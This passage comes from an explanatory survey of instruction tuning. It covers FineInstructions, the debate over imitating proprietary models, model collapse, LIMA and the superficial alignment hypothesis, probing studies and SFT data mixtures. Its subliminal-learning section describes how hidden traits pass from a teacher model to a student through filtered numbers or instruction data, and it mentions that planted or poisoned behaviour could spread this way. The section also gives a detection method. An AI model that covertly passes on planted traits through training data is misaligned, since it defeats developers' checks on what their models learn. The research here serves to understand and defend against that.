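Even millions of synthetic examples contain far less text than a pretraining corpus. Some developers now mix instructions into late pretraining, but *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) replaced the whole corpus with instructions and responses. Its method resembles FLAN's, but it uses about 18 million templates instead of 620.

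They collected queries that people had typed into chatbots, search engines and forums, and trained a small model to turn each into a template. "How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet?" might become "How do I get [substance] out of [material]?" Another model matched each template to web documents that could fill the gaps and supply an answer. For a page about candle wax on tablecloths, a 3-billion-parameter model would fill in "candle wax" and "a cotton tablecloth" and then mark the passage that answers the question. At least 80% of each response had to come directly from the document. To save computing time, the model wrote only the first and last few words of a passage, and a program copied the rest. A judge model then rated each question-and-answer pair from 1 to 5, and they kept only those rated 4 or higher.

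Patel and colleagues then trained models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on equal numbers of tokens, all derived from the same documents. These are the results for the larger corpus, of about 300 billion tokens:

| Training text | MixEval | MixEval, hard questions | MT-Bench-101 | How often judges preferred the FineInstructions model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 24.0 | 17.1 | 3.5 | 63.6% |
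| Rephrased documents | 22.8 | 18.4 | 3.6 | 65.1% |
| Generated questions and answers | 27.1 | 18.9 | 3.4 | 76.1% |
| Mixture of rewriting tasks | 24.5 | 16.7 | 3.6 | 65.9% |
| FineInstructions | 33.0 | 21.8 | 3.9 | |

MixEval takes its questions from existing benchmarks and reports the percentage answered correctly. MT-Bench-101 uses open-ended requests and scores the responses out of 10. Language models judged the responses on all of these tests. On a smaller corpus of 23 billion tokens, the MixEval score rose from 17.8 with the original documents to 31.7.

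The model in the first row of the table is a weak baseline because it had no instruction tuning, which any developer would add before releasing an assistant. The experiment therefore doesn't show that FineInstructions beats ordinary pretraining followed by SFT. The comparisons with other rewritten corpora are more informative, because those models had also trained on questions and answers, and FineInstructions still did best. Counting only training tokens also leaves out the computing power needed to write over a billion pairs. Patel and colleagues concede that models with ordinary pretraining are probably better at predicting general text, and that their own models tend to give long answers even when a short one is needed.

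### Whether imitation copies style or ability

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) raised a serious objection to Alpaca and its successors. The team fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's responses, and crowdworkers rated the models' outputs as competitive with ChatGPT's. On targeted tests of ability, however, the models closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the imitation data covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the raters, who seldom checked facts, rewarded it. The team concluded that open developers would gain more from improving base models than from imitating proprietary ones.

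Patel and colleagues still cite this work for the claim that data from frontier models only helps other models imitate them superficially. Later results suggest that claim is too strong. Supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's responses improved a Qwen base model's competition mathematics far more than large-scale reinforcement learning did. A program can check those answers, so style can't explain the difference.

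The two findings are compatible. Many of ChatGPT's responses in 2023 stated a conclusion without showing how to reach it, so a student model trained on them can learn to sound correct without becoming more accurate. A long solution to an equation includes every step, and SFT trains the student on each one. Qwen's base model had probably also been pretrained on far more mathematics than LLaMA had, so SFT had more existing knowledge to build on.

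Instruction tuning can teach a model skills without teaching it new facts. Han and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which it failed to add knowledge and sometimes damaged the knowledge the model already had. A model trained on a thousand well-written answers about Tanzania will learn how to answer questions about countries, but it won't learn the capital of Mongolia from them.

### Whether errors and sameness build up

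A student model can also copy its teacher's mistakes and pass them on to models trained on its output. Shumailov and colleagues (2023) trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and found that rare kinds of text gradually disappeared, which they called model collapse. In instruction data, unusual requests, dialects and minority opinions might disappear first.

Wang and colleagues raised similar worries about their own method, Self-Instruct. They expected most of its benefit to go to tasks common in pretraining text, and warned that it could amplify stereotypes. Some features of the method limit the damage. Six of the eight instructions in every prompt were written by people. When GPT-3 wrote responses, the solved examples in its prompt came from a fixed set of seed tasks, so a wrong response could not become an example for later ones. The same untuned GPT-3 also wrote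 everything added to the pool, so there was only one generation of copying.

Model collapse also depends on discarding the original data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that the error stopped growing when each generation's synthetic text was added to the human text instead of replacing it. In practice, developers mix sources, collect prompts from real users, and filter the teacher model's output.

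FineInstructions gets its variety from users' queries and most of its wording from human documents, which should keep invented facts to a minimum. No template accounts for more than 0.09% of its instructions, but the number of different templates in use grows slowly as documents are added. Patel and colleagues fitted a formula in which this number rises with the number of documents to the power of 0.24, so doubling the documents adds only about 18% more templates. Variety is also limited because about half of the instructions come from a single collection of search queries.

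### Terms of use

Taori and colleagues limited Alpaca to academic research, partly because LLaMA's licence was non-commercial and partly because of the OpenAI terms that also led Databricks to have its employees write data. Such terms can matter more to a company than the price of the data.

Developers usually avoid restrictions on training with another model's output by choosing a teacher model whose licence permits it. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and explicitly allowed others to train on its output. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 also allows this, provided that the resulting model's name begins with "Llama". Closed providers have generally kept their restrictions, so a developer needs to record which model wrote each example and under what terms. That can be difficult with public datasets, which often combine responses from several teachers.

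### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Checking a teacher model's responses for errors may not reveal everything a student model will learn from them. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out any response that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a student, starting from the same base model, on the rest. The student often named the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

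How strongly a student model picks up its teacher's trait depends heavily on the training method. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both teacher and student, and the trait was a love of cats. After full fine-tuning on 25,800 number lists, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. With LoRA at rank 1, the smallest possible adapter, it did so 87% of the time.

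Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had dismissed subliminal learning as fragile because of such results in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at middle ranks, disappeared with full fine-tuning, and usually depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with its training prompt, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. Feng and colleagues dispute part of this. Nief's team had used one learning rate for all ranks, and when Feng's team tuned the rate for each rank, the effect was strongest in the smallest adapters. Full fine-tuning also passed on the trait strongly when the student trained on 500,000 different lists. Repeating 10,000 lists up to 40 times did not have the same effect at the higher ranks.

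One explanation is that the teacher's preference for owls slightly changes how often it outputs certain numbers. A student with the same parameters can match those frequencies most easily by changing in the same direction as the teacher, so it acquires the preference too. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested part of this explanation by replacing the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random in the same overall proportions. In three versions of Pythia, a small research model, 40% to 92% of the effect remained, compared with 5% to 36% in four larger OLMo models.

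If this account is right, the teacher and student need to be closely related, and Cloud and colleagues found that they had to share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same for OLMo and Qwen models with 7 billion parameters. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher named the cat 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training.

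Tang and colleagues have since found weaker transfer between models that do not share a base. They trained many students under different settings and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
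| Same starting parameters, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared base model, but it is usually small. The last column covers only the students that beat every control, so the typical effect across all students is even smaller.

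Ordinary instruction data can carry traits too. In phantom transfer, a variant that Feng and colleagues also studied, a teacher model that favours, for example, the United Kingdom answers Alpaca's instructions, and filters remove every answer that refers to the country. A student trained on the remaining answers still picks up the preference, sometimes across model families. Researchers later found faint traces of the preference in those answers, which people and models could often spot. These traces probably explain why the preference can transfer between unrelated models.

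Skills can transfer the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher model that had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy. The teacher answered 11,000 unrelated Alpaca instructions, and a student from the same base model trained on the answers. In the most successful version, the student counted letters with 59.8% accuracy, about 32 points above the base model. Neither a control student trained on the untuned model's answers nor a student from a different model family improved. When the two models are closely related, a student seems able to learn more than its teacher's responses show, contrary to a common assumption in the imitation debate.

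The risk is greatest when a model trains on the output of a related model, which is common because companies often use one version of a model to write data for the next. Choosing a teacher from another model family reduces the risk. If that isn't practical, developers can train a second student on responses from an unmodified version of the teacher and compare how the two students behave on questions unrelated to the training data. The comparison has to use the same training method as the final model, since a dataset with no visible effect in one run may have a strong effect in another. Most of the traits studied so far are simple preferences, and researchers do not yet know how readily more complex behaviour passes between models, whether by accident or because someone planted it.

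## Why the trained model can do tasks it was not trained on

Nobody can write a training example for every request users will make, so instruction tuning is only useful if it transfers to tasks outside the data. FLAN's results on held-out clusters showed that it does. Wei and colleagues ran three ablations, experiments that remove or vary one part of a method, to find out what the transfer depends on.

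### FLAN's three ablations

They first varied the number of task clusters in training. They held out entailment, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering for testing, and trained on one to seven of the other clusters, adding those with the most tasks first. The average score on the held-out tasks rose as clusters were added and had not levelled off at seven. Sentiment analysis was the only cluster that added almost nothing. Each new cluster also brought more datasets, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of new kinds of task from the benefit of more tasks.

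Wei and colleagues then tuned models of five sizes, from 422 million to 137 billion parameters. Tuning substantially raised scores on held-out tasks for the two largest models, with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but lowered them for models of 8 billion and below. The researchers suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks had used up the small models' capacity, while the large models had room left to learn how to follow instructions.

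Later results do not support a general minimum size. T0 (11 billion parameters), the T5 model trained on Flan 2022 (3 billion) and the model that Mishra and colleagues tuned (140 million) all transferred to new tasks. The capacity explanation also looks doubtful. If 40 tasks were too many for a model with 8 billion parameters, Flan 2022's roughly 1,800 should have been too many for one with 3 billion. The later models differed from FLAN's in both pretraining and tuning data, and either difference could explain why their results differed.

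The last ablation removed the instructions. In one version, the model trained on bare pairs such as "The dog runs." and "Le chien court." In another, a label naming the task and dataset replaced the instruction. Both versions did substantially worse than FLAN on four held-out clusters. The model trained on bare pairs was at a disadvantage because the test used instructions and its training had not. But Wei and colleagues tested the model trained with labels twice, once with instructions and once with labels, and it did worse than FLAN both times. Training on many tasks therefore can't account for all of FLAN's improvement.

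### What InstructGPT did outside its training data

InstructGPT could often follow instructions in languages other than English, though its fine-tuning data was mostly English. Ouyang and colleagues found that it could also answer questions about code, which was rare in that data. In one example, given a prompt in French asking for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote more story requests in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

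This evidence is informal, because the researchers chose prompts that illustrated the behaviour and did not count how often it occurred. InstructGPT often replied in English to requests in other languages. When asked what a list in a short program was for, it gave an explanation that was not quite right, and GPT-3 could answer the same question about half the time. InstructGPT had also gone through reinforcement learning, so SFT may not be the only cause of the behaviour.

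Transfer has limits. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories about the benefits. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training prompts with false premises. The model was trained mostly to do what the prompt asks, so it saw few examples of telling the user that a question makes no sense.

### Two explanations

One explanation is that the model learns a general skill of working out the task from its description. When the tasks and templates vary, the model has to rely on the wording of the prompt. Training then favours ways of using the wording that work across all the tasks, and the model can apply them to a description it has never seen. This explanation fits FLAN's first and last ablations, and the card-game experiments described earlier, in which varied instructions helped SFT models adapt to new rules.

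*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposes a rival explanation, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this account, the base model can already write a recipe, but it can also write a recipe website's comments section, and tuning makes it write the recipe.

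There is good evidence for the hypothesis that instruction tuning mainly draws out abilities the model already has. FLAN's tuning data is probably too small to teach dozens of abilities from nothing, and the model got much better at translation without being tuned on any translation data. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of good examples should be enough for tuning.

Supporters of both accounts can agree that pretraining supplies most of the abilities. They disagree about whether the model has to learn the link between an instruction and its response during tuning or already has it before tuning.

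### LIMA and its thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a creative writing forum and 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. They kept a version of the model from between the fifth and tenth pass over the data, which at 32 examples per update had received only 160 to 310 updates.

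Crowdworkers compared LIMA's responses to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

To test transfer, the researchers graded the model's responses to 20 prompts with no related example in the training data, such as a request for a stand-up routine about a power company. They rated 45% of the responses excellent, 35% acceptable, and 20% failures. In a wider sample of 50 prompts, most of which had a related example, the failure rate was 12%. Both samples are small, and the researchers graded their own model.

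Training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 16 times as much Stack Exchange data did not improve the quality of its responses, as graded by ChatGPT. But a very small amount of a different kind of data helped a great deal. LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten live chats. When the team added 30 conversations and trained again from the base model, the new version failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty conversations can hardly teach a model to converse from scratch, so this is good evidence that the model had most of the ability before it saw them.

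### Base models with no tuning at all

If tuning only selects a manner of responding, a well-designed prompt should be able to do the same. Before testing this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how much tuned models differ from their base models. They had Llama 2's chat version answer 1,000 requests, always taking its most probable next token. For each token the chat version chose, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked that token.

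The base model ranked the tuned model's token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. A 300-token response would therefore contain about 23 tokens that the base model was unlikely to choose. Most of these expressed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", while the two models mostly agreed on the tokens that carried facts. The models differed most near the start of a response.

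These figures make the base model look more capable than it is, because at every step it was continuing text that the chat version had written. Once a response begins "Thank you for asking! The", an answer is the natural continuation. A few tokens can also matter a great deal, since disagreement on one digit in a calculation can make the answer wrong even if the models agree on 99% of the other tokens.

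The team's prompting method, called URIAL, avoids the problem by having the base model write the whole response. The prompt contains a general description of the assistant and three fixed examples, whose answers acknowledge the question, give details in a list and close with a summary. In ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and accuracy on 1,000 instructions from nine datasets, base models prompted this way matched or beat some tuned models, including Mistral-7b-Instruct, which had SFT, and Llama-2-70b-chat, which had SFT and RLHF. The prompt changed none of the base model's parameters, so any ability the responses showed came from pretraining.

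However, URIAL's examples pair instructions with answers, so a supporter of the task-reading account could reply that the model learns the link between instructions and answers from the prompt.

### Training on responses alone

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter base models on the responses from LIMA's data, replacing every instruction with an empty string. The models could learn what a good response looks like, but not which response belongs to which instruction.

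A model judge then compared each resulting model with one trained normally on the full pairs, correcting for length. Equal models would each win 50% of the time. Llama 2 trained only on responses won 43.3% of comparisons, while the base model won 2.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%. The OLMo result is informative because its developers had not deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining. The result also held after the researchers removed most of the responses that began by restating the question, since these might have revealed the instruction.

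This is hard to explain unless the base model already links instructions to suitable responses. Hewitt and colleagues tested for this link by giving base models an instruction and two good responses, one written for it and one written for a different instruction. Llama 2's base version gave the matching response the higher probability 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned version (77.4%). After a request for a tiramisu recipe, the base model may therefore give the recipe a higher probability than a travel plan, yet give a second recipe request a higher probability than either.

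The team went on to train models on a single narrow task, with both inputs and responses, and test them on ordinary requests. These are the win rates against normal instruction tuning:

| Training data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
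| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only to write poems usually writes an ordinary biography when asked for one, and writes verse only when a request resembles its training data. Fine-tuning on chess made no clear difference, so not every kind of fine-tuning has this effect. The chess examples were lists of moves and contained almost nothing resembling a prose answer.

Even three hand-written rules had an effect on a base model's responses. The researchers put the rules in a simple program and multiplied the base model's probabilities by the program's. The rules gradually raised the chance of ending the response, discouraged repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. Llama 2 with these rules won 24.4% of comparisons. None of the rules depends on what the instruction asks for, so the ability to respond to its content had to come from the base model.

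The models that used narrow tasks or rules still lost about three-quarters or more of their comparisons. They produced recognisable answers but fell well short of a model trained on good instruction data.

### Training on misleading definitions

The task-reading account predicts that models trained on damaged instructions should perform worse. Kung and Peng (2023) tested this in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* by training T5 on prompts that combined a task definition with examples. They stripped some definitions of all meaning except the permitted outputs, which for a film review task would leave little more than "positive" and "negative". In other prompts, they kept the format of the examples but gave wrong answers. Models trained on either kind of prompt did about as well as models trained on the originals.

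On new classification tasks, a T5 model instruction-tuned on little data matched the reference answer 43% of the time. Random guessing among the permitted answers matched it 42.6% of the time, and untuned T5 matched it 30% of the time. Nearly all of the 13-point improvement from tuning could therefore come from giving a permitted answer, without the model being any better at choosing the right one.

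This finding can be reconciled with FLAN's last ablation, in which removing the instructions clearly hurt performance, because the simplified definitions still listed the permitted outputs, whereas a bare input lists none. FLAN's instructions may have helped partly by specifying the form of the answer. The guessing comparison covers only classification with little data, so it doesn't show that larger tuned models ignore what a task means. FLAN's gain of more than 35 points on science questions is far too large for guessing to explain.

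### Where more data keeps adding ability

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, the most direct reply to LIMA, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) argue that LIMA and its successors mostly tested chat, where a change of style can greatly improve answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following or multi-step questions, and scored the answers with standard benchmarks.

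Scores kept rising with the number of examples, D, roughly as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is the score and b is a number fitted to each model and task. If b were 10, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.26. The formula can only hold for a limited range, since no score can pass 100%.

The team also gave Llama 3 8B either LIMA's examples or 1,000 examples of the task in the test. They measured accuracy and asked GPT-4o which model's response it preferred:

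| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | Judge preferred LIMA data | Judge preferred task data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions (SubQA) | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was wrong far more often. This result weakens much of the evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, because the best-known results for LIMA, URIAL and response-only training come from people or models rating open-ended answers. Such ratings may miss the abilities that a small dataset fails to bring out.

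Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the models' mistakes to see what the extra examples taught. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full datasets. The researchers conclude that the hypothesis is at best an over-simplification.

Their evidence on transfer is weaker. The training examples and the test usually came from the same task, so a rising curve shows that training on mathematics improves performance on mathematics. It doesn't show that the training helps with other tasks, or that the model gained a new ability rather than learning to use an existing one more reliably.

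The researchers also wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended. Training the model on older multi-step questions, which contained no information about these events, raised its score on direct questions about them from 8 to 32. The model must therefore have become better at guessing or at using related knowledge. When the researchers then supplied the news, by further fine-tuning or in the prompt, the trained model used it better than the base model did.

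### How much information tuning adds

Part of the dispute comes from vague words, since "superficial" and "capability" can mean many things. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a quantity. The complexity of a task T at a score of δ, given a model with parameters θ, is the length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches that score:

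C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

The program might contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a small LoRA adapter. The hypothesis is then that a pretrained model lets short programs do many tasks that would otherwise need very long ones.

For Olmo 3 32B, a program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, was enough to reach 72.2% on GSM8K. The untuned models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Reaching 78.4% took about 150 kilobytes, and much longer programs gave no substantial improvement. This helps to reconcile LIMA with the reply to it, because a tiny amount of information gets most of the score and each further point takes far more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used model versions from the end of the first phase of pretraining, before the midtraining that adds instruction data to Olmo 3.

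A model may still need a long program to do a task well after pretraining alone. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its best mathematics score, while the version with full post-training gained little from anything beyond about 1.25 kilobytes. The post-training data included GSM8K's own training problems, which may explain part of the difference. Without pretraining, the same model started from random parameters and never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K, whatever the researchers added, compared with 67.6% with pretraining.

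The measure counts the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it, so a prompt that took a thousand attempts to discover counts as no more complex than one that worked the first time. The true minimum cannot be computed, so every figure is an upper limit.

If tuning mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, the better of two base models should usually stay ahead after SFT. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine data mixtures and gave them all the same SFT. The average correlation between accuracy before and after SFT was 0.49 for the smaller models and 0.59 for the larger. Correlations were high for science and commonsense questions and weak for tests of word meaning. Fan and colleagues suggest that SFT reorganises how models handle such language tasks. Chance may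 be a simpler explanation in some cases, because small models often score close to guessing on these tests and each correlation is based on only nine mixtures.

### What changes inside the model

Researchers can also compare a model's internal states before and after tuning, often with a probe, a simple classifier trained on those states. If a probe can separate true statements from false ones, the model represents the difference in a usable form, even if its answers don't reflect it.

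In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used probes on six base models and their post-trained versions. The probes could tell true negated statements, such as "Paris is not in Italy", from false ones almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered badly when asked whether the statements were true, and post-training fixed their answers. These models already had the information before post-training, which changed how they turned it into an answer.

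Post-training could also make this worse. Laubrock gave the models German texts and asked whether a person or an AI had written each one. Probes again separated the two kinds well, but the models' answers did not, and after post-training the answers were on average even less sensitive to the difference. In the two models with published versions from each stage, this drop in sensitivity happened during SFT.

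Laubrock joined the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another to find where the change was. The lower layers mattered for the authorship task and the middle layers for negation. Tuning therefore changed more than the last step before the output, though it left most of the model's representation of the text intact. From about halfway up the network, the tokens after the text, where the question is, carried the change. Laubrock also cites Minder and colleagues, who found much of the effect of chat tuning at the chat template's markers, which lie between the user's text and the answer.

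Laubrock added 2,000 news texts, correctly labelled as human-written or AI-written, to a fine-tuning set. The tuned model became better at identifying AI-written newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but it tended to reverse the labels on chat messages, classifying human-written ones as AI-written. A probe trained on the base model's representations of news texts made the same mistake. Fine-tuning apparently made the model rely on a feature that the base model already represented, and that feature has the opposite association with AI writing in chat. If this result is typical, transfer depends on how the base model already groups texts, even when those groupings don't suit the new task. This could also help explain how behaviour planted through poisoned examples spreads to tasks those examples didn't cover.

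The German texts are private, so other groups can't repeat the authorship experiments exactly. The work on negated statements uses public data.

### Skills that pretraining did not supply

The explanations differ most clearly over a skill that the base model lacks. Suppose an invented language appears nowhere in the pretraining text. If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, a model tuned on a thousand varied examples of other tasks will produce confident, well-formatted translations that are wrong. If the task-reading account is right, a model that has learned to use descriptions should be able to translate short sentences when the prompt contains the grammar and a word list, because it can combine skills it already has, such as looking up words and reordering them. Without the grammar and word list, it should also fail.

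A developer could also train on thousands of translations into the invented language. Under both accounts the model could improve, since SFT can change any parameter, but it should improve slowly and only on tasks close to the practised one. The power-law curves for mathematics look somewhat like this, although the base models had certainly seen mathematics before. The Olmo model with random parameters is the only case here where the skill was definitely missing, and tuning achieved almost nothing. It is an extreme test, though, because the model lacked language as well as arithmetic.

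For ordinary requests to a strong base model, the evidence favours the superficial alignment hypothesis. The strongest evidence is that response-only training works even though it never shows the model an instruction. The hypothesis is weaker where an answer takes many correct steps, and where an instruction contradicts the model's habits, as in the card game with changed rules. In both cases, varied instructions and worked examples teach the model more than a change of style. A developer who wants a pleasant general assistant may need only a few thousand good examples. One who also wants it to do mathematics should plan for many more, and should measure the result with something other than a judge's preference.

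## Choosing how much of each kind of data to use

A developer who wants one model to chat, do mathematics and write programs has to decide how much of each kind of data to include. Dataset sizes are a poor guide, because they mostly reflect how easy the examples were to collect.

### Capping the large sources

The simplest mixture pools everything, so each source's share matches its size and a very large source takes up most of the training. A common remedy is to stop counting a source's examples beyond some limit K. If source i has nᵢ examples, its share is

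share of source i = min(nᵢ, K) / Σⱼ min(nⱼ, K)

where min(nᵢ, K) is the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose a developer has 500 letters, 3,000 programming problems and 30,000 labelled film reviews, and sets K at 3,000. The sources then count as 500, 3,000 and 3,000, for a total of 6,500.

| Source | Examples | Share without a cap | Share with K = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 500 | 1.5% | 7.7% |
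| Programming problems | 3,000 | 9.0% | 46.2% |
| Film reviews | 30,000 | 89.6% | 46.2% |

FLAN's mixture had a cap of this kind.

The cap also changes how often each example appears in training. Suppose training draws 33,500 examples, the combined size of the three sources. Without a cap, each example appears about once. With the cap, each letter and each programming problem appears about five times, while only about half of the reviews appear at all. Each letter therefore appears about ten times as often as each review on average, which gives the letter writers more influence over the model.

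If K is 500 or less, every source gets an equal share. The model would then go through the letters about 22 times in the same run and probably memorise many of them.

In *DynamixSFT*, Shin, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared equal shares for each dataset with shares proportional to dataset size. They trained Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on two open collections, Tülu 2 (16 datasets) and Tülu 3 (19 datasets). Averaged over ten benchmarks, equal shares scored 1.8 to 4.8 points lower in all four comparisons. They attribute this to the imbalance in how often the model saw examples from small and large datasets. They did not test proportional shares with a cap, an intermediate approach.

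### Counting examples or tokens

A data source's share of the examples in a mixture can be very different from its share of the tokens. Suppose half the examples are film reviews with 5-token answers and half are mathematics problems with 500-token solutions. The solutions then make up 99% of the response tokens. To get equal numbers of response tokens from both sources, the developer would need 100 reviews for every mathematics problem.

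The token count matters more than the example count when the training program averages the loss over all response tokens, but the example count matters more when the program averages within each response first.

Measuring each share of the data in tokens or in examples can have a large effect on the trained model. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, sorted the Tülu 3 data into six groups by skill and tried giving each group an equal number of tokens or an equal number of examples. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 51.9 with equal tokens and 42.7 with equal examples. On HumanEval, a programming test, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 71.3 with equal tokens and 51.2 with equal examples. Published shares are hard to compare unless developers say which unit they used.

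### Two published mixtures

Liquid AI used one SFT mixture for its four LFM2 models with 350 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and another for LFM2-8B-A1B. The latter has 8.3 billion parameters but uses only 1.5 billion of them for each token. The *LFM2 Technical Report* gives these shares:

| Category | Smaller LFM2 models | LFM2-8B-A1B |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 26.6% | 16.3% |
| Instruction following | 17.1% | 11.3% |
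| Answering from retrieved documents | 13.2% | 8.3% |
| Real-world chats | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Tool use | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| Preferred responses from preference data | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 7.4% | 26.2% |
| Long documents | 6.7% | 3.2% |
| Code | no separate category | 10.2% |
| Other | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Total examples | 5.39 million | 9.24 million |
| Sources | 67 | 79 |

Liquid AI mostly kept the earlier data and added mathematics and code, so the two mixtures are more alike than their percentages suggest. The share of instruction-following data fell from 17.1% to 11.3%, even though the number of examples rose from about 920,000 to about 1.04 million. Mathematics examples grew about sixfold, from 400,000 to 2.4 million.

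LFM2-8B-A1B scored 74.2 on MATH 500, a set of difficult mathematics problems, while the 2.6-billion-parameter model scored 63.6. On IFEval, LFM2-8B-A1B scored slightly lower, 77.6 against 79.6. The two models also differ in design and size, so the scores don't show how much of either gap came from the data.

To design the mixtures, Liquid AI first tuned a model for one skill at a time. Each result approximates the best score the model can reach on that skill with the available data and training method. The company then combined the skills and adjusted the balance. If a model scores 80 on tool use when trained for that alone and 65 after training on the combined data, the developer knows that combining the data lowered the score by 15 points and can look for the cause.

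The usual way to measure a source's effect is to remove it and train again, and Longpre and colleagues used this method to help set the weights in the Flan Collection. The number of training runs grows with the number of sources, so testing each of LFM2's 67 sources once would take 67 more runs. Testing every combination is infeasible, because even seven sources can form 127 different sets.

About 80% of Liquid AI's data is English, and Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish share the rest equally. The company spread these languages across most of the skill categories instead of giving them a separate category, so the data also includes tool use in Korean and mathematics in Arabic.

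Other developers' datasets cover many of the same skills. *Tucano 2 Cool* (Corrêa, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes an SFT dataset for Portuguese models that covers retrieval, code, tool use and step-by-step reasoning. Tülu 3 contains a much larger share of mathematics than LFM2's mixtures. Mathematics made up about half of the tokens in the version that Li and colleagues used.

A mixture can also change partway through training. *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (Song, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how China Telecom trained its Ruyi2 models on about 4 million examples in two stages. The first stage used varied general instructions, and the second used much more mathematics and code. The second stage also included a fixed share of general examples from the first, to keep the models from forgetting what they had learned.

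### How sources help and harm each other

Training on one kind of task can improve or damage performance on another, and training on task A can affect task B differently from how training on B affects A. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, measured these effects in 751 fine-tuning runs, using five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

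Most studies of transfer compare separate datasets, which differ in subject as well as task. Siboni and Rostami instead had GPT-5-mini write eight types of exercise from one set of 110 research papers on the control of movement. The types included definitions, multiple-choice questions, explanations of causes, critiques of a study's methods, and multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. They used the 88 oldest papers for the training data and the 22 newest for the test questions.

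Each run trained on 6,000 examples, divided equally among one or more of the types. The researchers left the type they wanted to test out of training, so any change in its score had to come from the others. They then fitted the scores with a simple sum:

score on the target = constant + Σ (effect of each source in the mixture)

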